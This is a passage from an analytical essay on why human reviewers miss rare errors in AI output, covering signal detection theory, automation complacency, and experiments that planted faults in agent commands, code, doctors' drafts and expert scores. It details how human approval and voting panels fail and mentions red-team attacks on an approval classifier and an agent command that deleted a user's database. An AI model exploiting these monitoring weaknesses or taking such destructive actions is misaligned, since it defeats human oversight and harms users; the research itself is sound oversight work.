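The design can't prove that rarity caused the difference, because the two readings also differed in setting. Evans and colleagues could not realistically raise the share of cancers in a real clinic to 50%. They argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have worked against their result. But a false alarm in the laboratory didn't send a healthy woman for further tests, and that alone might have made the readers more willing to report cancers.

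A better controlled test used airport screeners, though they were newly trained. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how Wolfe and colleagues had them check five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

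People also seem to learn how common each kind of target is. In the mobile game *Airport Scanner*, players look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appear less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The very rare items may also have been less familiar, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. For AI review, the result suggests a problem with judging vigilance by how many corrections someone makes, since a reviewer who fixes awkward wording all day might still miss the one draft with an invented test result.

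A 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues, however, found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. Part of the disagreement between studies may come from what they measure, because a radiologist can become more reluctant to report disease without becoming worse at recognising it. Gur's team reanalysed its data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits such reluctance.

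### Why a good reviewer can miss most rare errors

Signal detection theory explains how rarity alone can raise the miss rate. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion of each output can be scored as a number. Sound outputs average 0 and faulty ones average some higher number, *d′* ("d prime"). Scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The larger *d′* is, the better the reviewer can tell the two apart. Because scores vary, some sound outputs look more suspicious than some faulty ones, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold and report an error only when a score exceeds it.

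An ideal reviewer for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally costly should report an error whenever the output is more likely faulty than sound. If a proportion *p* of all outputs are faulty, the odds of a fault before looking are *p*/(1 − *p*). An impression of strength *x* multiplies those odds by e^(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting the result equal to 1 and solving for *x* gives the best threshold:

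threshold = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d′*

When half the outputs are faulty, the second term is zero and the threshold lies midway between the two averages. As faults become rarer, the threshold rises, because a moderately suspicious output is then more likely to be sound. For a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, the formula gives the following results.

| Prevalence | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
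|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 9 |

This reviewer is equally perceptive and careful in every row. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors, and the reviewer misses nine while raising about one false alarm in every 2,000 outputs. With the threshold kept at 1.0, the reviewer would catch eight of the ten but also reject about 157 sound outputs. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the policy that misses nine errors is better than the one that keeps the threshold at 1.0.

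In the last column, the number of missed errors falls from 79 to 9 per 1,000 outputs as the miss rate rises from 16% to 90%. This matters for the rival claim because it would take a great deal of work in which errors are this rare to produce most of the missed errors.

Under the theory, however, routine errors can have the higher miss rate. Suppose that 30% of outputs in hard cases are faulty and the reviewer has a *d′* of only 1. The ideal reviewer misses 64% of those errors, compared with 90% in routine work with a *d′* of 2 and a prevalence of 1%. If the *d′* for routine work is 3 instead, the routine miss rate drops to 51% and the ranking reverses. Human error theory gives reason to expect that people miss mistakes on hard problems most often, but they can miss easier errors even more often if those errors are rare enough and not too obvious.

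In practice, a miss and a false alarm are rarely equally bad. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal threshold falls by ln(*k*)/*d′*. In the bottom row of the table, giving a miss 10 times the weight of a false alarm reduces the miss rate from 90% to 56%. Giving it 99 times the weight cancels out the rarity and brings the rate back to 16%, but also brings back those 157 rejected outputs. An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch rare errors must accept many false alarms, and a manager who complains about each one teaches reviewers to raise their thresholds. Experiments show that people respond to such weights to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, though prevalence mattered more than reward.

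Radiologists already seem to treat a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm. In the clinic they missed 30% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases. At a prevalence of 1%, those rates would be ideal for a reader who considered a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation is rough, because it pools 14 people and relies on only 100 cases, but it suggests that telling radiologists how serious a missed cancer is would change little.

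### Thresholds, haste and wandering minds

An ideal reviewer inspects work just as carefully when errors are rare as when they are common, and changes only how readily they report an error. When errors are rare, real people may also look less or answer before they have finished thinking.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that haste explains most of the effect. They had 20 young adults search for a tool among up to 18 pictures of objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Among the other half, the miss rate rose from 10% when 50% of the displays held a tool to 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. With the correction key, the rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, and the rise was not statistically significant. Almost all of the corrections turned a miss into a hit, so people had often seen the tool as they were already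 pressing "absent", the kind of error James Reason called a slip.

The results without the correction key fit signal detection theory closely. As misses rose, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then to 0.06%. Converting each pair of average rates into *d′* gives about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, as the theory predicts if only the threshold moves. But when participants had the correction key, they corrected most of the extra misses a moment later. Being poised to press "absent" can evidently produce the same statistics as a considered judgement that the target probably isn't there, so a good fit doesn't settle which of the two happened.

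Wolfe and colleagues have evidence that haste does not fully explain the misses. When they gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, the miss rate stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the participants may have just waited before starting to search. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier on Security, 2010) reproduces a research abstract describing a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as a lower threshold for answering "present" would predict, but they did not rush their very frequent "present" answers. If people missed rare targets only because they hurried through the most common answer, they should have hurried through "present" here too.

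Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains missed tumours, because their participants spent less than three seconds on each display, whereas a radiologist, by their account, typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Approving an AI agent's command can be nearly as quick as a trial in their experiment, though. If the command runs as soon as someone clicks, that person has no time to reverse the decision, as participants could with the correction key.

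There is also good evidence that people look less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as prevalence falls, searchers look directly at fewer of the objects in each display. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, writes that the usual explanation for missing rare targets is that people set a stricter threshold for reporting one and give up the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in the title of their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and tracked how often participants' attention drifted from the task.

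The explanations call for different remedies. A chance to undo the last decision should help people who answered too fast, and changing the rewards should help people whose threshold is too high. Neither would do much for a reviewer whose attention had wandered. The radiologists' results may have more than one of these causes. If only their threshold had changed between the laboratory and the clinic, their false alarms should have dropped from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. With so few cases, the discrepancy could be due to chance, or the radiologists could have been slightly worse at telling abnormal cases from normal ones in the clinic.

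### When more reviewers make it worse

Having several people check each output and vote reduces missed errors when reviewers are usually right and their mistakes are independent, because they are then unlikely to miss the same error. The prevalence effect undermines both conditions, since reviewers who all see mostly correct outputs tend to raise their threshold for flagging an error.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows this by reanalysing two experiments from 2021. Students at Vanderbilt University classified images of white blood cells as "blasts" (cancerous) or not. They practised with feedback and then worked without it, and the experimenters told them the proportion of blasts before each block of images. In the first experiment, 39 students saw blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. In the second, 57 students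 saw 50% blasts and then either 10% or 90%.

At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the abnormal cells. Epping and colleagues then simulated panels by drawing one, three, five or seven of the students' answers to each image and taking the majority. Larger panels generally missed fewer abnormal cells and wrongly flagged fewer normal ones at moderate prevalences, but at 10% they missed more of the abnormal cells.

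The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three reviewers independently detects an error with probability *q*, the majority detects it when at least two of them do, which has probability

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

A majority vote of independent reviewers catches an error more often than a single reviewer does if each has a better than even chance of catching it, and less often if each has a worse than even chance. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance, the majority catches the error 78% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the majority catches it only 22% of the time. With seven such reviewers the figure falls to 13%, because voting favors the more common answer and most reviewers miss the error.

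A second reviewer can still help, because the damage comes from requiring a majority. If a single objection is enough to stop an output, three independent reviewers who each have a 30% chance of catching a fault will stop a faulty output 66% of the time. Their false alarms also add up, which may be unacceptable where nearly all outputs are sound. Many software teams let any reviewer block a change, so Epping and colleagues' result applies more directly to panels that label data by vote, the setting they address. In a field experiment, they also test changes to the feedback that labellers receive.

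### Watching a machine that usually works

A person overseeing an AI system monitors something that already does the job, often while doing other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this situation with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They were also supposed to notice any faults the routine missed.

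An earlier report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For some participants the routine always caught 14 of them, for some it always caught nine, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. When the routine missed a fault, there was no alarm. A green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer of one gauge moved off centre, and the participant had ten seconds to respond. The experimenters had told participants that the routine was imperfect and needed supervision, but also to focus on steering and fuel.

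Participants who worked with the varying routine were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the constant routine caught far fewer throughout. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but still caught fewer faults than the first. The researchers called this reduced monitoring of a steady system automation complacency, though the participants were also attending to two other tasks, as instructed.

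Complacency did not differ significantly between the constant routine that caught 14 faults and the one that caught nine, although the first missed an eighth of the faults and the second missed nearly half. This counts against the prediction that reviewers miss a larger share of errors as a system becomes more accurate, at least over that range. But the groups were small, and even the better routine was poor by the standards of aircraft systems.

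The effect also depended on participants having other tasks. When they only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability didn't matter, so monotony alone did not cause complacency here. Mackworth's participants also had a single task, and their detection did get worse, but they watched for two hours without a break, and each jump of the pointer lasted only a moment. Someone who approves an agent's requests while answering email is more like the busy pilots, whose attention went to the work that visibly needed it.

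Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested reliability levels closer to those of real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and had to notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which got worse as participants gained experience with the system. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. This supports the prediction that the earlier experiment had not confirmed.

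Bailey and Scerbo also found that people monitored worse when the displays were more cognitively demanding, and performance on those displays kept falling as people gained experience. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which appears to report the same two studies, ranks the complexity of monitoring among the most important influences on performance. Making outputs easier to check might therefore help more than urging overseers to be suspicious. The result also makes it harder to separate routine work from hard cases, because people did poorly when failures were both rare and took effort to recognise.

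### From pictures and gauges to text and code

The prevalence effect has been found in a broad range of tasks, but most of them are visual. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists searches for letters, weapons, driving hazards, tumours and skin lesions. Checking a contract or a program requires more reasoning than these searches. A screener can find a gun in a bag by looking at the right spot and recognising it, but a reviewer can read every line of a program and still have to work out what it does when two users save the same file at once.

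Signal detection theory can describe a code reviewer's judgement, but *d′*, the reviewer's ability to tell faulty programs from sound ones, is harder to treat as fixed. A programmer can run the code, look up a function or trace a value through several files, and each step makes a faulty program easier to recognise. *d′* then depends partly on how much checking the reviewer does, and the same amount of checking finds fewer faults when faults are rare. Rarity could therefore have a larger effect for code than for pictures. The effect could also be smaller, since automated tests may expose a fault that the reviewer would never have looked for.

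Even in visual tasks, people do not always miss the rarer category. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies that an AI system had passed on to humans as too difficult. When one type of galaxy made up most of the images, people became less accurate on the *common* type, whichever type it was. The researchers suspect that a long run of identical answers looked wrong to participants and made them doubt themselves. Epping's students had learned the proportions in advance, so they had no such reason for doubt.

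Rarity can also change what people count as an error. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen a category as clear examples of it become scarce. A moderator who rarely sees a real threat, for example, may start to flag remarks that are merely rude. Cox contrasts this with the ordinary prevalence effect and examines the role of feedback in both. Much AI review provides little feedback. Reviewers usually hear about a false alarm from the person whose work they delayed, but a missed error may not be discovered for months, if ever.

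## Experiments that plant errors in routine AI output

Most of the research on rare targets used pictures and gauges. Since 2025, several teams have run experiments that planted errors in AI-generated commands, code, messages or scores. In each of the four experiments that report a miss rate, reviewers missed more than half of the planted errors. But the experiments differ in how rare the errors were, how repetitive the work was and how easily a careful reviewer could have judged the output.

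### One dangerous command among many prompts

In the largest of these experiments, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary requests. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, and the other 910 approved it. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts.

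The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can explain only roughly 4% of the misses. If everyone had blocked the command at the early rate, about 179 testers would have stopped it instead of 143, and 874 would still have let it through. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, or may never have thought of the prompts as something to read. The decline could also partly reflect which testers remained, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

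Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of the agent's requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so some of them were evidently reading the commands.

The company also ran the same commands through its classifier, the automated check that has since taken over most approvals. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

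| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. If so, a human second check helps least with the commands that the automated check misses. The 5% figure is based on only six commands, but the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

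It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to real work. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and the 910 would include anyone who read and understood the command but reasoned that it could only damage a disposable test environment. People working on their own code have more reason to check a command and know better what it would destroy. On the other hand, people who know they are taking part in an evaluation may be more careful than usual.

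Because each tester received only one planted command, the experiment also can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch almost any dangerous command, or whether every tester reads about one prompt in seven. Choosing reviewers better could help an organisation only in the first case.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent that the classifier allows to run for longer without interruption, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. If the planted commands were of the kinds the classifier is designed to block, the 89% figure overstates its performance. An outside test is somewhat reassuring. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. The choice of commands is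 less of a concern for the human testers' figure, because obvious dangers should have been easier for them to catch too.

This experiment comes closest of the planted-error experiments to the conditions in the rival claim. The prompts were frequent and repetitive, the error was rare, and a competent reviewer who read the command should have recognised the danger. Anthropic doesn't report showing the command again to the 910 testers who approved it. Doing so would have shown how many of them could see the problem once they looked.

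### Code that passes its checks

Many of those testers may not have read the command at all. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who mostly did check but still missed errors. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it was visibly broken and failed the checks that participants had to pass before submitting it. In the other two, it had a silent defect that those checks didn't catch. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

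Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a miss rate of 61%, excluding one attempt that produced no usable data. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so these reviewers' confidence ratings would have been little help in identifying the bad reviews.

In one task, a participant could check the agent's work and still miss the error. The agent had to calculate each member's balance from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example, asking the agent to check its work or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. A participant who ran that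 test still had to notice that the answer was wrong, correct the code and check the correction.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 attempts through these stages.

| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
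| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific risk in the task. Only six of those 29 stopped at the required checks. The other 23 did extra work that was unlikely to find the problem but would have looked like diligent review in an activity log.

Most of these failures don't resemble slips of attention. One participant said that when the tests and required checks passed, they assumed the solution was correct, an assumption James Reason would have called a rule-based mistake.

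Rarity can't explain why participants missed the silent errors either. The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, and half of those errors were silent. Boredom is also an unlikely cause, because the six tasks were varied and fit in one session. The only one of the rival claim's conditions left is that nothing prompted a closer look. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but those differed from the silent ones in more than visibility. A visibly broken program might return no result at all, which is a much cruder error than mishandling a refund.

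Some of the silent defects may have been hard for these reviewers. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The seven people who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 39% for the 23 intermediates and 17% for the six beginners. This difference suggests that inattention was not the only reason people missed defects. Frequent use of AI agents had no detectable relationship with success.

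The results also suggest that effort mattered. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost one point out of five more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes time spent repairing the defect.

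A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly broken task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and two more fixes would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Participants also fixed roughly 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure in that round came before or after them, so seeing the failure first produced no clear overall gain.

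Giving participants feedback on their own work seems to have helped more. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but they interpreted the evidence better and seem to have chosen more relevant tests. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

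### Doctors' messages and experts' scores

A reader with the right knowledge can often spot an error in a letter directly, without writing a test. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

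In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error. On average, the doctors missed about 67% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. The miss rates for the four errors must therefore have been close together, which means the doctors missed a possible emergency about as often as a typo. This fits the prediction that an error's importance does little to make it noticeable, although four errors are too few to establish a pattern.

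Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, according to Medical Economics. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors must have made edits but left the error in. As with the programmers who ran irrelevant tests, a record of changes would show that these doctors had worked on the draft, but not that they had missed the error.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but 18 messages is a small number for vigilance to decline over, and the study used only one proportion of faulty drafts, so it can't show the effect of that proportion. Trust may also explain the missed errors, since 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the tool's performance, but too few doctors distrusted it for a useful comparison.

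The reviewers in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had much better conditions. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria without AI help. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, with a warning that it could be wrong and an instruction to "verify, don't copy". They rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors were suitable for analysis.

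The experts disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors, even though they could compare the AI's scores with their own. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct AI scores. These rates imply a *d′* of about 1.1, a modest ability to tell correct scores from wrong ones. The experts caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

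The experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, which suggests that the videos were often hard to score. The errors they missed therefore can't all count as failures on routine work. The missed errors also did limited damage. When experts saw a planted error, they left their own scores unchanged 79% of the time, and of the scores they revised, 17% moved towards the false one. Reviewers who have already scored a video can miss an error in the AI's score without adopting it. Dong and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so they can't say how much scoring the videos beforehand protected the experts.

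### Quick acceptance and the effort of checking

Code reviewers sometimes make a decision on every line. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests the next line of a program and occasionally offers a deliberately wrong one, such as a line that counts down where the program needs to count up. A student who accepts the wrong line fails an "attention check". The 55 students, all from one university programming course, didn't know about the checks.

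Students who more often accepted suggestions by pressing tab also failed more checks. The correlation was strong (0.73, where 1 is perfect), but partly because of how it was measured, since a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts the wrong lines. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, though this correlation was much weaker. Hutchison and colleagues don't report a miss rate, meaning the share of wrong lines that students accepted.

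Failing the checks was also only weakly related to how well the finished program worked, possibly because students recovered later. Those who failed more checks tended to run their code more often, and some may have accepted lines quickly, intending to test them afterwards. Accepting code before testing it can be sensible when nobody is using the program yet, but not when approving an agent's command that takes effect at once.

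Proper checking takes effort, which could itself wear reviewers down. Fan, Liu and colleagues had 60 people do three Python tasks, comparing three kinds of AI assistant with no AI. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, reports that the assistants lowered immediate workload and made people faster and more accurate. But stress and fatigue rose over successive tasks, and the effort of checking partly explained the rise. The researchers estimated this effort from signs such as failed runs, pauses and repeated changes to the code.

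*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload for people who had to understand existing code. The paper's explanation is that readers still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's output with their own understanding. The extra load was about the same for short and long pieces of code, and experience with the programming language did not reduce it. The two studies may have found different results because an assistant can do much of the work of writing code but less of the work of understanding it.

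Neither study measured missed errors, but they suggest that oversight may fail because checking tires conscientious reviewers, as well as through overload and boredom. If so, asking people to check everything more carefully could make their later reviews worse, in hard cases as well as routine work.

### Comparing the miss rates

The four experiments with a miss rate differ in what they count as a miss.

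| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | What counted as a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | One prompt per session | Approving the command | 86% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | 4 of 18 drafts | Leaving the error in the message | About 67% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 2 silent defects in 6 tasks | Not fixing the defect | 61% |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts | 34 of 120 scores, 26 of them analysed | Not disagreeing with the score | 56% |

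Some of the variation comes from these definitions. In four of their failures, the programmers recognised the defect but couldn't fix it. Without those, their miss rate would be 55%, almost the same as the experts'.

The experiment with the rarest error had the highest miss rate, which fits the prevalence effect. But its testers also had the quickest decisions to make and no work of their own to protect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity. More surprisingly, reviewers in the other three experiments missed more than half of the planted errors, even though between about a fifth and a third of the items contained one. In Jeremy Wolfe's visual searches, people missed 30% of targets even when only 1% of displays contained one. People reviewing AI work seem to miss many errors even when errors aren't rare.

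These rates are also far above the 9% that the HEART method gives for a fairly simple task done with little attention, though that figure is for doing a task, not for checking someone else's work.

None of the four experiments compared routine outputs with a matched set of hard ones, so they can't show that routine work has the higher miss rate. They do help with the claim about the total number of missed errors, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. If reviewers missed 56% of routine errors, the lowest rate in the table, and every error in hard cases, routine work would still produce more missed errors whenever it contained more than about 1.8 times as many errors (1 ÷ 0.56). At Anthropic's 86%, it would need only about 1.2 times as many. If real reviewers perform anything like this badly, which kind of work produces more missed errors depends mostly on which kind contains more errors.

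### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors could be easier to catch than the errors AI systems make on their own. Researchers need errors with a clear right answer, so they tend to leave out the doubtful ones. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video or on which the experts had no clear consensus. One of their videos contained an error that nobody had planted: the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system spotted the mistake, but all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

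A planted error may also fit badly with the work around it. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command replaced the agent's real request, so an attentive tester might have wondered where it came from. Alexey Grigorev had no such clue, because the command that deleted his database seemed to follow from the work so far.

People in experiments are often on their guard, too. One of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly in the second round. Researchers with only a few dozen participants also have to plant errors often, which should make people more willing to report one.

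Other features of these experiments make errors harder to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their silent defects to pass the checks, but many of an AI system's own errors crash the program or fail a test. The miss rate for silent defects therefore probably overstates the miss rate for all errors in AI-written code. The stakes are also lower in an experiment. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more when the stakes were high. The doctors were answering fictitious patients, whereas a real patient's doctor might remember that the child has diabetes.

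Experiments also usually measure a single moment of review, but at work a programmer or a colleague might notice the refund error the next day. Hutchison and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse what students did with suggestions long after accepting them, and that deliberately wrong suggestions don't fully reproduce the mistakes an AI system makes on its own.

Researchers could make these tests more realistic by reusing errors that AI systems made in real work and people later discovered, much as Evans and colleagues reused old mammograms. The tests would still leave out errors that nobody found, which may be the hardest to notice.

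The comparison with hard cases depends partly on whether natural errors are easier or harder to catch than planted ones. If reviewers miss only 30% of the natural errors in routine work, that work would need about 3.3 times as many errors as the hard cases, instead of 1.8 times, before it was certain to account for more of the missed errors.

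## Experiments that compare easy and hard tasks

A few researchers have compared easy and hard tasks directly. They mostly found that people tend to accept more wrong AI answers as a task gets harder, which goes against the rival claim, at least as a claim about miss rates.

### Mazes of three sizes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested one exit, and participants could accept it or pick another. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy at exactly 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. They measured overreliance as a miss rate, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

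In the first study, 340 participants did mazes of 10×10 squares (easy), 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard). Half did easy and medium mazes, and the other half did only hard ones. Within each group, half saw only the AI's suggested exit. The rest also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

Among people who saw only the exit, overreliance was clearly higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The estimated difference was 3.97 (95% credible interval 2.53 to 5.48). These numbers are on the statistical model's scale and can't be percentage points, because some of its other estimates exceed 100. If they are log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 50 times as high on medium mazes. Someone who accepted 2% of wrong suggestions on easy mazes would then accept about half of them on medium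 ones, or about 20% at the lower end of the interval. Overreliance was highest on the hard mazes.

Human error theory predicts this, since people are also worse at noticing their own mistakes on hard problems. But most people could trace the route through even a 50×50 maze if they were patient enough, so the researchers mainly varied how laborious the check was, rather than how hard it was. Their result therefore also applies to some routine work, such as checking a long but simple code change that a programmer could follow line by line but would prefer not to.

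The study also left out most of the conditions that would cause failure under the rival claim. One suggestion in five was wrong, so errors weren't rare, and to avoid tiring people, the researchers gave each participant at most 30 mazes in the main part of the study. An earlier attempt with a different task is another reason for some caution. Participants answered questions about one-paragraph or five-paragraph Wikipedia passages, and the researchers stopped early because the effects looked small. Many participants had skimmed the longer passages for keywords, so those may not have been much harder.

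### More tedious or harder?

A study of data analysis also found slightly more overreliance on hard tasks. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) gave people ten minutes to search 2,000 social media posts from a fictional city for signs of an epidemic. An AI suggested posts to most of the participants. About 36% of the posts concerned illness in the easy version, and about 9% in the hard version.

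People followed suggestions more often in the hard version (57% of the time, against 50%), although the AI was less accurate there. Of the suggestions they accepted, 3.0% were irrelevant in the hard version and 1.5% in the easy one.

However, reading a single post took the same skill in both versions. The hard version was more tedious, as Ha and colleagues intended, so both count as routine work. The doubling also doesn't show that people became less careful, because equally careful people will accept roughly twice as many irrelevant posts if a less accurate AI offers twice as many. Calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many irrelevant suggestions people saw and rejected. The study is weak evidence for either side, though researchers sometimes cite this kind of result as showing that people over-rely on AI when work is difficult.

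### Paying for a check, or making it easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted to explain overreliance as well as measure it. They argue that it is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit, perhaps unconsciously, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. Many psychologists instead treat overreliance as a bias that AI advice causes more or less inevitably.

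In the first study, highlighting the AI's route had no detectable effect on overreliance in easy mazes, where people could find the exit quickly anyway, or in medium ones. It reduced overreliance in hard mazes, presumably because checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much less work than solving the maze. The second study replaced the line with written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which people had to match to the maze step by step. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with the line, and no lower than with no explanation.

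A small third study made the AI's errors almost impossible to overlook by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants in this condition accepted a wrong suggestion.

The fourth study tested the effect of pay. All 114 participants did hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. If the estimates are again read as log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50, and about 12 times as high without the highlighted route as with it. Making the check easier reduced these errors more than multiplying the reward by 50, at least for sums this small.

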